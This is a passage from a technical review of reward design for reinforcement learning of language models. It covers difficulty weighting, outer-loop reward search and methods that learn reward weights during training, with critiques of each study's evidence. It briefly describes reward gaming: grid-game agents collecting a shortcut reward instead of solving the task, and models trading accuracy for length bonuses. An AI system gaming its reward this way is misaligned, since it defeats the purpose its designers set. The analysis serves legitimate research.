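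Pass rates measured from the groups that affect training are also biased upward, because these groups must contain at least one success. In these groups, a prompt with a true pass rate of 1% has an average measured rate of 13%, while true rates of 5% and 10% are measured as 15% and 18% on average. A rule based on a single group can therefore hardly distinguish a prompt the model solves 1% of the time from one it solves 10% of the time.

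A steep function turns this noise into differences in training. With binary rewards, dividing by the correct count gives a success an advantage of 0.875 if it is the only one in its group and 0.375 if there are two, even for the same prompt. The smooth step changes only from 1.50 to 1.49 between those two cases, so it also can't distinguish a prompt with a 10% pass rate from one with 25%.

Averaging more rollouts makes a difficulty estimate more accurate, but the estimate may be less specific or out of date. A-GRAE calculates $\omega$ from 8,192 rollouts per batch, which makes it accurate to within a percentage point or two, but only for the batch as a whole. Matrenok and colleagues measure each prompt's difficulty from a set of saved answers that they can reuse in later runs. They can make this estimate more accurate by generating more answers, but it still describes the model before training.

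### Groups with no correct rollout

Without partial credit, the advantages in an all-wrong group are 0, and multiplying them by 2 or 1,000 changes nothing.

Even a rule meant to treat all prompts equally gives hard prompts less weight, because their groups are less often mixed. Dividing by the mean absolute deviation gives each mixed group the same weight, but groups of eight are mixed 99% of the time at a pass rate of 50%, 57% of the time at 10% and 8% of the time at 1%. Averaged over many groups, the 50% prompt still has about 13 times the weight of the 1% prompt. For plain GRPO the ratio is about 18. A rule could raise the average weight of hard prompts by giving their rare mixed groups a very large weight, but a single lucky rollout would then dominate the update.

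Zhou, Lu and colleagues present their resampling step as a way to find rare successes. For a prompt with a 5% pass rate, sampling four groups of eight instead of one raises the chance of seeing a correct answer from 34% to 81%, though they note that the real chance is lower because rollouts for the same prompt tend to fail in similar ways. But their method chooses which prompts to resample by weight, and a prompt with no success in its first group has a weight of 0. As long as four of the 16 prompts have mixed groups, the extra attempts all go to prompts the model has just solved at least once.

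DARO and DAPO discard the all-wrong groups and fill the batch with other prompts, so the model still learns nothing from the hardest prompts. Partial credit can give the responses in such a group different rewards, with the risks described earlier. Without it, the model needs more attempts at each prompt, as with the groups of 96 in the experiment on writing constraints.

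## Searching for reward values through repeated training runs

Each difficulty-weighting rule was designed by hand. Another approach is to try many reward functions and keep the one that trains the best model. An outer loop around ordinary training proposes a reward function, trains a model with it, scores the model on a separate measure, and uses the scores so far to choose the next reward function.

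In the notation used earlier, each pass evaluates $F(L(M, D; r))$ for a single reward function $r$. No formula gives this value, so we can only learn how good a reward function is by training with it. The number of training runs therefore limits how many reward functions we can try.

### From the optimal reward problem to reward code

Metoyer (2026) recounts in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* that the optimal reward framework of Singh, Lewis and Barto selects reward functions for evolutionary success across a range of environments. Niekum and colleagues used genetic programming to search for reward functions in 2010. Later work called AutoRL treated the reward, the algorithm and its settings as parts of one pipeline to automate.

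Eureka, published in 2024, used a language model to write candidate reward functions as code for simulated robots. An agent trains on each one, and the model then tries to improve the best function from the latest batch. The original setup had five rounds of 16 candidates, according to Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MLREF*. Metoyer notes that Eureka's rewards beat expert-written ones on most of its tasks.

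### Fifty rewards for grade-school mathematics

Ahmadi and colleagues applied this loop to training a language model. In each of five rounds, Kimi K2, a large model, wrote ten reward functions as short Python programs. Its prompt contained 20 training problems with their answers and, after the first round, a list of the earlier rewards with their scores. The team added each new reward to the three fixed, hand-set base rewards for answers and format, then trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on each sum for 500 GRPO steps, with four rollouts per prompt.

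The researchers ranked the rewards by F1 on the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K. Their F1 counts $C$ correct answers, $W$ wrong answers and $N$ responses without a readable answer:

$$F_1 = \frac{2C}{2C + W + N} = \frac{2a}{1+a}$$

Here $a$ is accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly. The second form follows because $C + W + N$ is the total number of questions. F1 is meant to balance correctness against format, but in this setup it gives the same ranking of models as accuracy.

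After the search, the researchers trained models on sums of the base rewards and several discovered rewards. The scoring rule for the last column below also accepts answers outside the required tags.

| Rewards added to the base | F1 | Accuracy | Accuracy, any format |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.609 | 43.8% | not reported |
| Best single reward | 0.787 | 64.9% | 66.9% |
| Best three | 0.738 | 58.5% | 67.7% |
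| Best five | 0.789 | 65.1% | 67.2% |
| One from each round | 0.795 | 66.0% | 67.3% |
| Five at random | 0.047 | 2.4% | not reported |

The gain over the base rewards is 22 points of accuracy, and chance is unlikely to explain it. In two more runs with new seeds, the best combination reached F1 scores of 0.789 and 0.771, far above 0.609. Ranking the rewards on the test set inflates the winners' scores somewhat, but probably not by 22 points. The base rewards were run only once.

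It is less clear how much of the gain comes from better mathematics. When answers in any format count, the score for the best three rewards rises by 9 points and catches up with the larger sets, so most of their apparent weakness came from tag formatting. The paper doesn't report this score for the model trained on the base rewards alone, which might gain as much or more. The comparison with other small models also omits the untrained Llama model, so the effect of training on the base rewards is unknown.

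Ahmadi and colleagues conclude that combinations of rewards train better models than the best single reward, but their evidence is weak. The best combination averaged 0.785 over three seeds, while the best single reward scored 0.787 in its only run.

### The contribution of the feedback

The average F1 of the candidates rose from 0.596 in the first round to 0.632 in the fifth, though it dipped in the third. Ahmadi and colleagues take this as evidence that Kimi K2 learned from the rankings. But the averages are very sensitive to failures. The worst candidate scored 0.059, which lowered its round's average by about 0.055 compared with a candidate that has no effect. That is more than the whole rise, so the trend could depend on which rounds happened to contain the failures.

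A typical candidate also helped little. In the first round, the averages were slightly below the 0.609 of the base rewards alone, and in the last round they were only slightly above it. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* reports the same pattern in control tasks, where the average candidate fails and finding a good one takes many runs.

The paper's main evidence that the ranked feedback produced the gain is the random set of five, which happened to include the worst of the 50 rewards. That reward ruins training even on its own. Three of the 50 failed badly, and about 72% of random draws of five would contain none of them, so a typical random set might have done much better than 0.047. The control shows that one bad reward can ruin the combined reward, which is a good reason to test each one before combining them. A test of the feedback itself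 would compare these 50 rewards with 50 that Kimi K2 wrote without seeing any scores.

### Three rewards that ruined training

The failures help in understanding magnitudes because the paper gives their reward values. A wrong answer in perfect format earns 3.5 points from the base rewards and a correct one earns 8, so correctness is worth 4.5 points.

One failed reward added 3 points if the reasoning was between 100 and 400 characters long and subtracted 1 otherwise. The resulting model answered 9.4% of the questions correctly. Let $a$ be the chance of a correct answer with reasoning in that range and $b$ the chance with longer reasoning. The expected rewards are

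$$6.5 + 4.5a \quad \text{(in range)}, \qquad 2.5 + 4.5b \quad \text{(longer)}$$

Longer reasoning earns more reward only if $b - a$ exceeds 4/4.5, or 89 percentage points. The bonus is slightly smaller than the reward for correctness, but the model can get it every time, while longer reasoning only improves its chance of being right. A bonus can therefore outweigh a gain in accuracy even when it is smaller than the reward for a correct answer. This explains why the model kept its reasoning short, but not why accuracy fell as far as it did.

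A bonus of this size isn't necessarily harmful, however, since the best single reward in the search has the same range and also ignores the answer. It gives 3 points for at least three lines of reasoning, 2 for two lines, 1 for one and −1 for a missing reasoning section. The model trained with it wrote about six lines on average. Writing three lines doesn't interfere with solving a problem, and once every rollout in a group has at least three lines, the bonus cancels out of the advantages. A cap on length, by contrast, continues to conflict with correctness on every problem that needs a longer response.

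The second failure came from a smaller reward term, meant to stop the model from copying the answer. It subtracted 1 point if the correct answer appeared anywhere in the reasoning and added 1 otherwise. Since correct reasoning usually arrives at the correct number, the term usually penalized correct reasoning, and accuracy fell to 5.5%. GRPO's normalization probably made this worse. If all four rollouts are correct and only one avoids stating the result in its reasoning, that one gets an advantage of 1.73, whether the difference in reward is 2 points or 0.02.

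The third failure had the largest bonus, 5 points for a correct answer with at most 30 words of reasoning, and smaller bonuses for correct answers with longer reasoning. Accuracy fell to 3.0%, and nearly all responses contained a readable but wrong answer. Only correct answers earn the bonus, so it can't influence a model that never gives one. This contradicts Ahmadi and colleagues' argument that the bonus pushed the model toward short reasoning before it could solve any problems.

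The final model also earned less reward than it could have. Its average reward was about 3.8 at 3% accuracy, while a model with 43.8% accuracy would get about 5.5 without any bonus. Unstable training therefore seems a more likely explanation than successful optimization for the bonus. Early on, some short answers were probably right and earned very high rewards, which made all short answers more likely. Accuracy then fell, and groups with only wrong answers provided little training signal to reverse the change.

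### What the search varied

We can learn little about the best reward values from this search, because it kept the base values fixed and changed the structure and magnitude of the reward together. For example, when a response contains at least two written calculations, one of the top rewards adds 4 points if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. This widens the gap between correct and wrong answers from 4.5 to 8.5 points for those responses, but it also rewards written calculations. Its F1 of 0.779 could come from either change. Testing the same reward at half and double its size would have helped to separate the two effects, but the researchers used each reward only as written and gave all rewards equal weight in the sums.

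The search also used only one model and one set of problems. Each run covered at most 2,000 of the 7,473 training problems, so the search was unlikely to detect rewards that help late in training. The best reward depends on the model's usual output as well. For example, a bonus for three lines of reasoning would have no effect on a model that always writes ten.

### Twelve numbers in a grid game

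Metoyer's experiments search over reward settings more cleanly, although they involve no language model. They used PPO to train small agents on MiniGrid, a set of simple games about finding keys and opening doors. The agents got one reward for finishing the task and another for four events: seeing something new, picking up an object, dropping it, and opening or closing a door. Each event's reward had three settings: its weight, how much of the available reward one event used up, and how fast that reward refilled.

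Metoyer compared two ways of choosing these twelve numbers. CMA-ES samples candidates from a bell-shaped distribution and moves the distribution toward the best ones. Random search draws every candidate independently. Each method tried 120 candidates on two games with three seeds per game, which took 720 training runs per method. The score was the share of episodes solved, averaged over training.

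CMA-ES's best score in the original search was 0.707, compared with 0.610 for random search. Metoyer then retrained the top three candidates from each method with ten new seeds per game. The scores of all three CMA-ES candidates fell by 0.10 to 0.18, and those of all three random-search candidates rose by 0.02 to 0.11, which put every random-search candidate ahead of every CMA-ES candidate. Picking the highest of many noisy scores explains why the CMA-ES scores fell but not why the random-search scores rose. The new seeds may have suited the random-search candidates better. Three seeds per game in the original search were too few to rank the best candidates, and Ahmadi and colleagues used only one seed per candidate.

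Metoyer suggests, but did not test, that random search may have done well because only a few choices mattered. The better candidates tended to give positive rewards for picking up objects and using doors, and not to refill either reward. If those four yes-or-no choices were the only ones that mattered, about one random candidate in 16 would get them all right, or seven or eight out of 120.

The final comparison used 20 new seeds and added a game that neither search had used. It also included a reward that Metoyer had designed by hand for an earlier paper.

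| Reward added to the task reward | DoorKey | UnlockPickup | KeyCorridor (new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.286 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| Bonus for novelty | 0.603 | 0.006 | 0.064 |
| Best from random search | 0.867 | 0.294 | 0.298 |
| Best from CMA-ES | 0.837 | 0.349 | 0.457 |
| Designed by hand | 0.903 | 0.073 | 0.768 |

Both searched rewards helped on the new game. The CMA-ES reward did better there, although the two were statistically indistinguishable on the games used for the search. With only one reward from each method, this comparison doesn't show that CMA-ES generally finds rewards that transfer better. The hand-designed reward, which counted only the key and the locked door in the new game, did best. In that game, knowing which events mattered helped more than tuning the reward values for generic events.

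Metoyer also tested the CMA-ES reward against a shortcut that did not exist during the search. A new action let the agent collect all available event reward at once, without doing anything in the game. On DoorKey, the score fell from 0.829 to 0.136, below the 0.286 of agents with no added reward. Agents collected only slightly more event reward per episode with the shortcut (0.637 on average) than without it (0.592), so making the reward easy to get was enough to stop most of them from learning the task. A search can only reject rewards for failures that occur in its own runs, so a reward that looks safe in short runs on one task may still be exploitable elsewhere.

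### Fewer runs and cheaper runs

Li, Tan and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Scripted Search*, tried to reduce the number of training runs a search needs. They worked on simulated robots, a power grid and traffic lights, where training on a single candidate reward takes about ten minutes to two hours. Earlier methods pass only a few high-scoring candidates back to the language model that writes the rewards. In such searches on seven robot tasks, 77% of the candidates neither improved on the best score nor appeared in any later prompt, so the information from those runs was wasted.

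The ARBO method gives a language-model agent access to the full history: every candidate's code and score, how each reward component changed during training, and any error messages. The agent searches these files, keeps notes on what may have gone wrong, and writes the next batch of candidates. It can't change the scores. A fixed schedule determines when it refines the best reward and when it starts afresh, because without one the agent may keep refining the same design.

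On ten tasks with two robot hands, ARBO reached an average success rate of 91.8% with 128 candidates. Eureka, the best of the five other methods, reached 79.2%. ARBO's score after 64 candidates was higher than any other method's final score, so it needed at most half as many runs to outperform them. Its advantage was largest on the power grid, where feedback is sparse, and nearly disappeared for traffic lights, where the agents get feedback at every step. Hiding past results from ARBO's agent reduced performance more than removing its notes did.

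To achieve these savings, the agent read about 177,000 tokens per candidate, compared with about 4,000 for Eureka. The extra reading is worthwhile when each candidate takes an hour to train. Every search used a single training seed, which is a bigger concern. With 128 candidates, some of the best scores may be partly due to luck, as in Metoyer's search.

The other way to save compute is to use less in each run. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) did this for GRPO in *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning* by testing settings on a smaller model from the same family and stopping unpromising runs early. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the settings they found raised average accuracy on four tests from 75.9% to 79.7%. Random search with the same time budget reached 77.6%.

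The search covered six settings, including the learning rate and the KL penalty, but no reward values. Tuning on a smaller model might work less well for reward values, because the effect of partial credit depends on how often the model succeeds, and a smaller model usually succeeds less often. The smaller model's best partial-credit ratio could therefore be wrong for the larger model, even if both learn well at the same learning rate.

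### Searches over magnitudes alone

*ERFSL* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to searching over reward sizes alone, in another simulated control task. It separates writing the reward components from choosing their weights. A language model first writes one component for each requirement, such as good service or low energy use. It then proposes five sets of weights, receives a summary of the resulting training runs, and selects which weights to raise or lower.

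In one test, the researchers made the weight on energy use 500 times too large. The search met all the requirements after an average of 5.2 rounds, or about 26 training runs at five per round. If it had to undo the whole error, it changed the weight by a factor of about 3.3 per round. A smaller language model needed 8.6 rounds. The test shows that a search can correct a gross error in a reward's size with fairly few training runs. But the search stopped as soon as it met the requirements, so the test doesn't show whether a weight of 1 is better than 1.5.

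MLREF also sets weights separately, for simulated robots, by combining a language model's judgment with the correlation between each component's reward and the agent's performance during training. Multiplying a component's values by ten doesn't change this correlation, so it can suggest which components to favor but not how large to make their values. It also doesn't distinguish a component that improves performance from one that merely rises along with it.

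The most thorough outer loop for language models does not change the reward. In *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) train eight copies of a model in parallel. Copies that fall well behind on a validation set take the parameters of a stronger copy, and the procedure randomly changes some of their settings. On a set of logic puzzles, eight independent runs averaged 75.4% on the test questions with well-tuned initial settings and 40.9% with poor ones, while the population reached 77.6% and 76.4%, respectively. The researchers used the validation set for every decision and the test set only for reporting, which avoids the ranking problem in the search by Ahmadi and colleagues.

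The search for these puzzles varies the learning rate, the number of rollouts and even the algorithm, but correct answers always earn 1 and wrong ones 0. Varying the rewards too would add very little, since there are only two outcomes. The runs have no KL penalty and use AdamW, so multiplying the rewards by ten has the same effect as dividing the gradient-clipping threshold by ten, and the search already varies that threshold.

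The omission matters more in another of their experiments, where agents complete everyday tasks by writing code. The training reward is the share of checks passed, so passing three out of four earns 0.75, while the final evaluation counts only tasks that pass every check. The search could also have varied the partial-credit ratio. The validation score doesn't depend on the training reward, so it would have remained a fair measure.

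Searches have so far shown that adding reward components can raise a language model's score on one benchmark, and that a good outer loop can make up for badly chosen training settings. None of the searches described here tests the size of a language model's rewards on its own. Xie and colleagues come closest, but they used a control task. Ahmadi and colleagues changed both the size of the reward and what it measured.

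Searching for reward values should be easier than searching for the structure of a reward program. Li and colleagues note that standard numerical optimizers don't suit reward programs because they can adjust the constants but not the structure. When a verifier already defines the outcomes, only the constants need to be chosen, and under GRPO with three outcomes, the only choice is the partial-credit ratio. In Ahmadi and colleagues' setup, testing five weights for the format rewards relative to correctness, with three seeds each, would take 15 runs, or about 12 hours at 48 minutes a run.

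## Learning reward weights within one training run

Fifteen short runs are practical for a 3-billion-parameter model, but not for a very large one. Several groups have therefore adjusted the reward weights during a single training run, as DARO does with its weights for prompts of different difficulty.

### The two-level problem and its gradient

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of $K$ components, such as correctness, format and brevity, with weights $w_1, \dots, w_K$. Let $J_k(\theta)$ be the average value of component $k$ for a model with parameters $\theta$, and let $F(\theta)$ be the separate measure the designer cares about. The two-level (or bilevel) problem is

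$$\max_w F(\theta^*(w)) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^*(w) = \arg\max_\theta \sum_k w_k J_k(\theta)$$

The inner level trains the model on the current weights, and the outer level changes the weights to improve $F$. Solving the inner level completely for every $w$ would take a full run each time, so the cheapest methods consider only the next update. With learning rate $\alpha$, plain gradient ascent gives

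$$\theta' = \theta + \alpha \sum_k w_k \nabla J_k(\theta)$$

A small increase in $w_k$ moves $\theta'$ in the direction $\alpha \nabla J_k(\theta)$, so by the chain rule

$$\frac{\partial F(\theta')}{\partial w_k} = \alpha\, \nabla F(\theta') \cdot \nabla J_k(\theta)$$

A component's weight therefore rises when its gradient points the same way as the gradient of $F$, and falls when the two conflict.

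This takes a lot of memory and compute for a large model because it needs a separate gradient for each component instead of one for their sum. For a model with 7 billion parameters, each gradient takes 14 gigabytes at two bytes per number. Estimating $\nabla F(\theta')$ properly also requires sampling new answers from the updated model, and sampling already takes most of a step's time.

The gradient also leaves out delayed effects. A format reward that lets the verifier read the answers might improve accuracy a hundred steps later, but the gradient for its weight doesn't include that improvement. If $F$ is accuracy and none of the sampled answers is correct, the estimate of $\nabla F$ is zero, and so is the gradient for every weight. The method then has no information about how to weight partial credit, although partial credit may be most useful to the model at that stage.

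The alternative is to let the inner training converge. At the optimum, $\sum_k w_k \nabla J_k = 0$, and differentiating this condition with respect to $w_k$ gives

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial w_k} = \nabla F \cdot H^{-1} \nabla J_k$$

where $H$ is minus the matrix of second derivatives of the weighted objective. This accounts for the whole of training, but for 7 billion parameters $H$ has about $5 \times 10^{19}$ entries. Approximations avoid storing it, but they still assume that training has reached an optimum, and language-model runs usually stop long before that.

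In simple cases the two-level problem has an exact answer. *From Data to Rewards* (Benechehab, Singer and colleagues, 2025) studies a model that predicts a number and whose reward is $-U$ times its squared error plus $\lambda$ times the entropy (spread) of its predictions. If the data are Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$, the reward scale that makes the trained model fit them best is $U = \lambda/(2\sigma^2)$. Doubling $\lambda$ therefore doubles the best $U$, much as the KL penalty and the reward scale trade off in language-model training. The paper tests the approach on tabular classification and on learned models of an environment, not on language models.

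### Learned rewards and PopArt

In *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018) used the one-step gradient to train a second network that gives a game-playing agent extra rewards. The agent trains on the game score plus λ times the learned reward, while the reward network trains to raise the game score alone. To avoid playing a new episode after each update, Zheng et al. reused the old one and corrected for the change in the agent's action probabilities.

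The learned reward improved results on all 15 Atari games that Zheng and colleagues tried, by more than 10% on nine of them. When the ordinary reward arrived only every 20 steps, it also improved results on four of five simulated robots but worsened them on the fifth. The Atari comparison is biased toward the new method, because Zheng and colleagues tried six values of λ, the weight of the learned reward, and four of another setting on each game and plotted the best results, while the baseline kept its default settings. They still needed full training runs to choose λ.

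*What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019) addresses the short-sightedness by letting the agent make many updates between changes to the reward and using another network to estimate the value of the rest of the agent's training. The method learns from many training runs, each starting with a new randomly initialized agent, whereas a large language model usually has only one.

PopArt adapts the scale of the learning targets instead of choosing weights. van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, wanted to replace a rule that clipped every Atari reward to between −1 and 1. Under that rule, eating a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man paid no more than eating a pellet. PopArt keeps a running mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the targets for the network that predicts future rewards, and trains the network on the normalized targets. Whenever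 these statistics change, it also changes the network's last layer:

$$W_{\text{new}} = \frac{\sigma}{\sigma_{\text{new}}} W, \qquad b_{\text{new}} = \frac{\sigma b + \mu - \mu_{\text{new}}}{\sigma_{\text{new}}}$$

This keeps every prediction the same in the original units. With PopArt and unclipped rewards, the agent learned to hunt ghosts. It did at least as well as the clipped version on 32 of 57 games, but the median improvement was only 0.4%, so the main benefit was removing the hand-set clipping rule.

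*Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) retested PopArt on the small game Catch with 12 seeds. An ordinary agent scored 0.99 with a reward scale of 1 but close to 0 with scales of 1,000 and 0.001. PopArt raised the score to 0.996 at a scale of 1,000 but didn't help at 0.001. *ANS* (2018) argues more generally that a normalized scale isn't necessarily the best one for learning, and instead adjusts the scale according to the agent's recent scores. GRPO has no value network, and its group normalization already cancels the scale, so PopArt is mainly relevant to PPO runs.

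### MORSE and its jumps to new weights

*Automatic Reward Shaping from Multi-Objective Human Heuristics* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combines the converged form of the outer gradient with random exploration. Its method, MORSE, starts with a test of task success and several hand-written rewards, such as one for speed and a penalty for effort. A small network sets the weights on these rewards according to the robot's current state.

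They first showed why the gradient alone isn't enough. In a modified pole-balancing task, the best fixed weights from a grid search gave about 50% success. Gradient updates from random starting weights reached 30%, and resetting the weights every five updates raised this to 50%. In a walking task, they trained with about 100 sets of weights and found many local peaks in performance, where a gradient method can get stuck.

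When progress stalls, MORSE jumps to new reward weights with probability $1-P$, where $P$ is the current success rate. It samples candidate weights at random and favors unfamiliar ones. To measure familiarity, it trains a network to imitate a fixed random network on the weights already tried; a large error on a candidate suggests that MORSE has not tried similar weights. After a jump, MORSE resets the policy network so that the robot explores again.

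The experiments tested MORSE on eight simulated robot tasks, including running, flying a quadcopter and lifting a cube. Three tasks were in MuJoCo and five in Isaac Sim, and each had two to nine rewards to balance. Over eight seeds, MORSE did better than gradient updates alone and about as well as weights tuned by experts. However, the success tests used movement limits taken from robots trained with those expert weights, so the experiments still depended on some hand tuning.

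The MORSE experiments did not include a language model, where the resets would be a problem. Resetting a small robot's policy wastes little compute, but resetting a language model means returning to the starting checkpoint and losing the training since then. Each jump would then take nearly as much compute as another run, which tuning within one run is meant to avoid.

### Two ways to change weights for language models

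Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with separate 0-or-1 rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. Their first method leaves the three weights fixed and multiplies the total reward by

$$0.5 + 1.5\tanh(\Delta \text{HV})$$

Here ΔHV is the latest checkpoint's contribution to the hypervolume, the volume of possible scores that the best checkpoints so far match or beat. The factor is 0.5 when ΔHV is zero and approaches 2 as ΔHV grows.

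This factor is the same for every answer in a step, so GRPO's standard normalization cancels it unless a KL penalty is part of the reward. Yet Lu and colleagues report that, with GRPO and weights focused on accuracy, accuracy rose from 83.2% to 85.0% and average length fell from 701 to 619 tokens. If their runs used the usual normalization, these differences are due to chance, and they give some idea of how large a gain would need to be to suggest a real effect. The factor can affect REINFORCE and RLOO, which don't divide by the standard deviation, but there it mostly acts like a temporary change in the learning rate.

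Their second method does change the weights relative to one another:

$$w_i \leftarrow \frac{w_i\, e^{\eta I_i/\mu}}{\sum_k w_k\, e^{\eta I_k/\mu}}, \qquad I_i = \nabla J_i \cdot \sum_k \nabla J_k$$

The ratio $\eta/\mu$ sets how fast the weights change. The term $I_i$ is essentially the one-step outer gradient with $F$ equal to the unweighted sum of the objectives. An objective gains weight if its gradient is large or improving it also helps the others. To save compute, the method calculates these gradients only for the model's middle layers.

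With GRPO, this method reached 83.6% accuracy with 650 tokens, while the three fixed settings reached 83.0% to 83.6% with 831 to 861 tokens. It also needed fewer steps to reach its best checkpoints, an average of 62.6 instead of 71.5, though each step took more work. But in the experiments with the first method, where some training settings differed, a fixed setting reached 83.7% with 650 tokens and almost the same clarity. Ordinary tuning may therefore explain as much of the gain as changing the weights during training does.

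### DRBO and the weakest measure

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *DRBO*, give more weight to whatever the model does worst. They standardize each measure to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on sampled answers and track its average $\bar R_j$. At regular intervals, they set

$$w_j \propto \frac{W_j}{1 + \bar R_j + \sqrt{2\ln t / n_j}}$$

where $W_j$ is the importance the designer gives measure $j$, $t$ is the number of steps so far and $n_j$ counts how often the algorithm has sampled that measure. A low average raises the weight. A second version uses the recent change in $\bar R_j$ and favors measures that are still improving.

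If the sample used for standardization comes from the start of training, every measure starts at 0. The "weakest" measure, which the rule favors, is then the one that has improved least since the start, not necessarily the one with the lowest raw score.

Chen and colleagues compared both versions with equal fixed weights. ASQA and ELI5 test long answers with citations, scored for fluency, correctness and citation quality. The shopping test has eight kinds of task. The numbers are averages over all the measures.

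| Test and model | Before training | Equal weights | Weakest first | Fastest growing first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA, Llama 2 7B | 44.5 | 46.1 | 47.1 | 47.6 |
| ASQA, Llama 3 8B | 43.6 | 48.7 | 49.2 | 47.7 |
| ELI5, Llama 2 7B | 28.1 | 32.6 | 31.7 | 32.6 |
| ELI5, Llama 3 8B | 35.3 | 36.5 | 36.9 | 36.8 |
| Shopping, Llama 3.2 1B | 36.9 | 34.7 | 36.3 | 34.0 |
| Shopping, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.2 | 38.9 | 39.5 | 38.2 |
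| Shopping, Llama 3 8B | 48.3 | 45.9 | 51.6 | 48.3 |

Favoring the weakest measure beat equal weights in six of the seven comparisons, but only the last gain, 5.7 points, is large. Part of that gain is due to equal weights making the model worse than it was before training.

Another result suggests that the smaller differences could easily be noise. When the researchers changed the relative importance of fluency, correctness and citations from 1:1:1 to 1:2:3, the fluency score under the second version rose from 24.1 to 33.1. They present this as a success, but the change made fluency less important, so it does not easily explain a 9-point gain.

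### Separate normalization in GDPO

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, keep the weights fixed but change what they multiply. GRPO adds the rewards and normalizes the sum, while GDPO normalizes each reward within the group first, much as *MO-GRPO* does:

$$A = w_1 A_1 + \dots + w_K A_K$$

GDPO then normalizes these sums over the whole batch. Suppose there are two rollouts and two 0-or-1 rewards. GRPO gives the better rollout the same advantage whether it scores higher on one reward or both. Before the batch normalization, GDPO gives it twice as large an advantage if it scores higher on both.

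On the tool-use task from *ToolRL*, GDPO raised average accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 39.2% to 40.9% for a 3-billion-parameter one, averaged over five runs each. GDPO normalizes the correctness and format rewards separately, which cancels the 6-to-1 ratio between their ranges. The accuracy gains are therefore further reason to doubt Qian and colleagues' conclusion that correctness needs the larger range.

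In mathematics, one reward was for a correct answer and the other for staying within 4,000 tokens. The table shows accuracy on AIME 2024, with the share of responses over the limit in brackets. In the last row, only correct answers could earn the length reward.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8 (91.5) | 23.1 (10.8) | 29.4 (6.5) |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4 (85.6) | 50.2 (2.1) | 53.1 (0.2) |
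| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7 (71.3) | 54.6 (2.5) | 56.9 (0.1) |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, length reward only if correct | 55.4 (85.6) | 53.3 (29.2) | 57.7 (12.3) |

GDPO did better than GRPO on both measures in every row, but with the plain length reward all three models ended less accurate than they started. They learned to give short answers within about 100 steps, which made them less correct. Cutting the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often the 7-billion-parameter model exceeded the length limit. On AIME, only a weight of 0.25 clearly changed this. Rewarding short answers only when they were correct worked better than changing the weight, and was the only setup in the table that raised accuracy above its starting level.

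That condition also puts the two objectives on a single scale. If the length reward has weight $v$, a short correct answer earns $1+v$, a long correct one earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The long correct answer has a partial-credit ratio of $1/(1+v)$. As Liu and colleagues tried lower weights, from 1 down to 0.25, this ratio rose from 0.5 to 0.8 and the share of overlong answers rose steadily. The ratio therefore had the expected effect, though the partial credit went to answers that were too long rather than partly correct.

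*Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) has since used GDPO to train a search agent. In *DVAO*, Jiang, Song and colleagues see drawbacks in summing either rewards or advantages and propose a variance-based alternative.

### From several objectives to one

Most of these methods balance objectives that each matter in themselves, such as accuracy and brevity. How many extra tokens to accept for a point of accuracy is a matter of preference, which no experiment can settle. When setting rewards for correct, partly correct and wrong answers, however, the designer usually wants only correct answers and uses partial credit as a way to get them. $F$ is then accuracy, and experiments can test which partial-credit ratio maximizes it.

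The one-step gradient carries over to this case. Let $c$ be the probability of the correct answer and $q$ that of the partly correct one, so that the model trains on $c + uq$ while $F = c$. For one prompt whose answers have independent scores, to first order in the learning rate,

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial u} = \alpha\, \nabla c \cdot \nabla q = \alpha\, c\, q\,(S - c - q)$$

where $S$ is the sum of the squared probabilities of all the answers. In the earlier simulation, where the model stalled on a mediocre answer, $c$ was 0.05, $q$ was 0.5 and $S$ was 0.32. The gradient is negative, so the method would correctly have lowered the mediocre answer's reward. But the factor $c$ makes the signal very weak when correct answers are rare. GRPO's normalization weakens it further, because $u$ affects only groups with all three outcomes.

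DRBO carries over less well. If "fully correct" and "at least partly correct" were separate measures, full correctness would usually improve more slowly, so DRBO would give it more weight. That would reduce partial credit while the model is still weak, when partial credit is most likely to help.

GDPO could be the most useful of these methods for partial credit, although these experiments did not test this use. A designer could split the reward into one component for answers that are at least partly correct, with weight $u$, and another for fully correct answers, with weight $1-u$. The total is then the usual 1 for a fully correct answer, $u$ for a partly correct one and 0 for a wrong one. With separate normalization, one partly correct answer among three wrong ones gets an advantage of $1.73u$, or 0.17 when $u$ is 0.1, whereas GRPO gives it 1.73 whatever the value of $u$. The later batch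 normalization divides every prompt's advantages by the same number, so partial credit stays small relative to full credit elsewhere in the batch.

### Training on a moving reward

Changing the weights during training gives the model a moving target to learn, and the MORSE experiments show that this can hurt performance. On artificial performance surfaces, jumping to new weights on a fixed schedule gave an average score of 0.50, worse than the 0.66 from never jumping. Making jumps less likely as performance improved gave 0.87. Scheduled jumps also hurt the simulated robots' performance, because the weights kept changing after the method had found good ones. Xie and colleagues advise letting the policy converge before each change to the weights and making the changes slowly, especially early in training.

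Lu and colleagues reply by proving that if the step sizes for the weights add up to a finite number and the gradients are bounded, the ratio between any two weights stays bounded. No objective can then lose all its weight, and the weights eventually converge. The proof doesn't show that they converge to good values. Chen and colleagues offer plots in which DRBO's weights level off, but fluency dropped at step 50 in one run, and they warn against training for too long.

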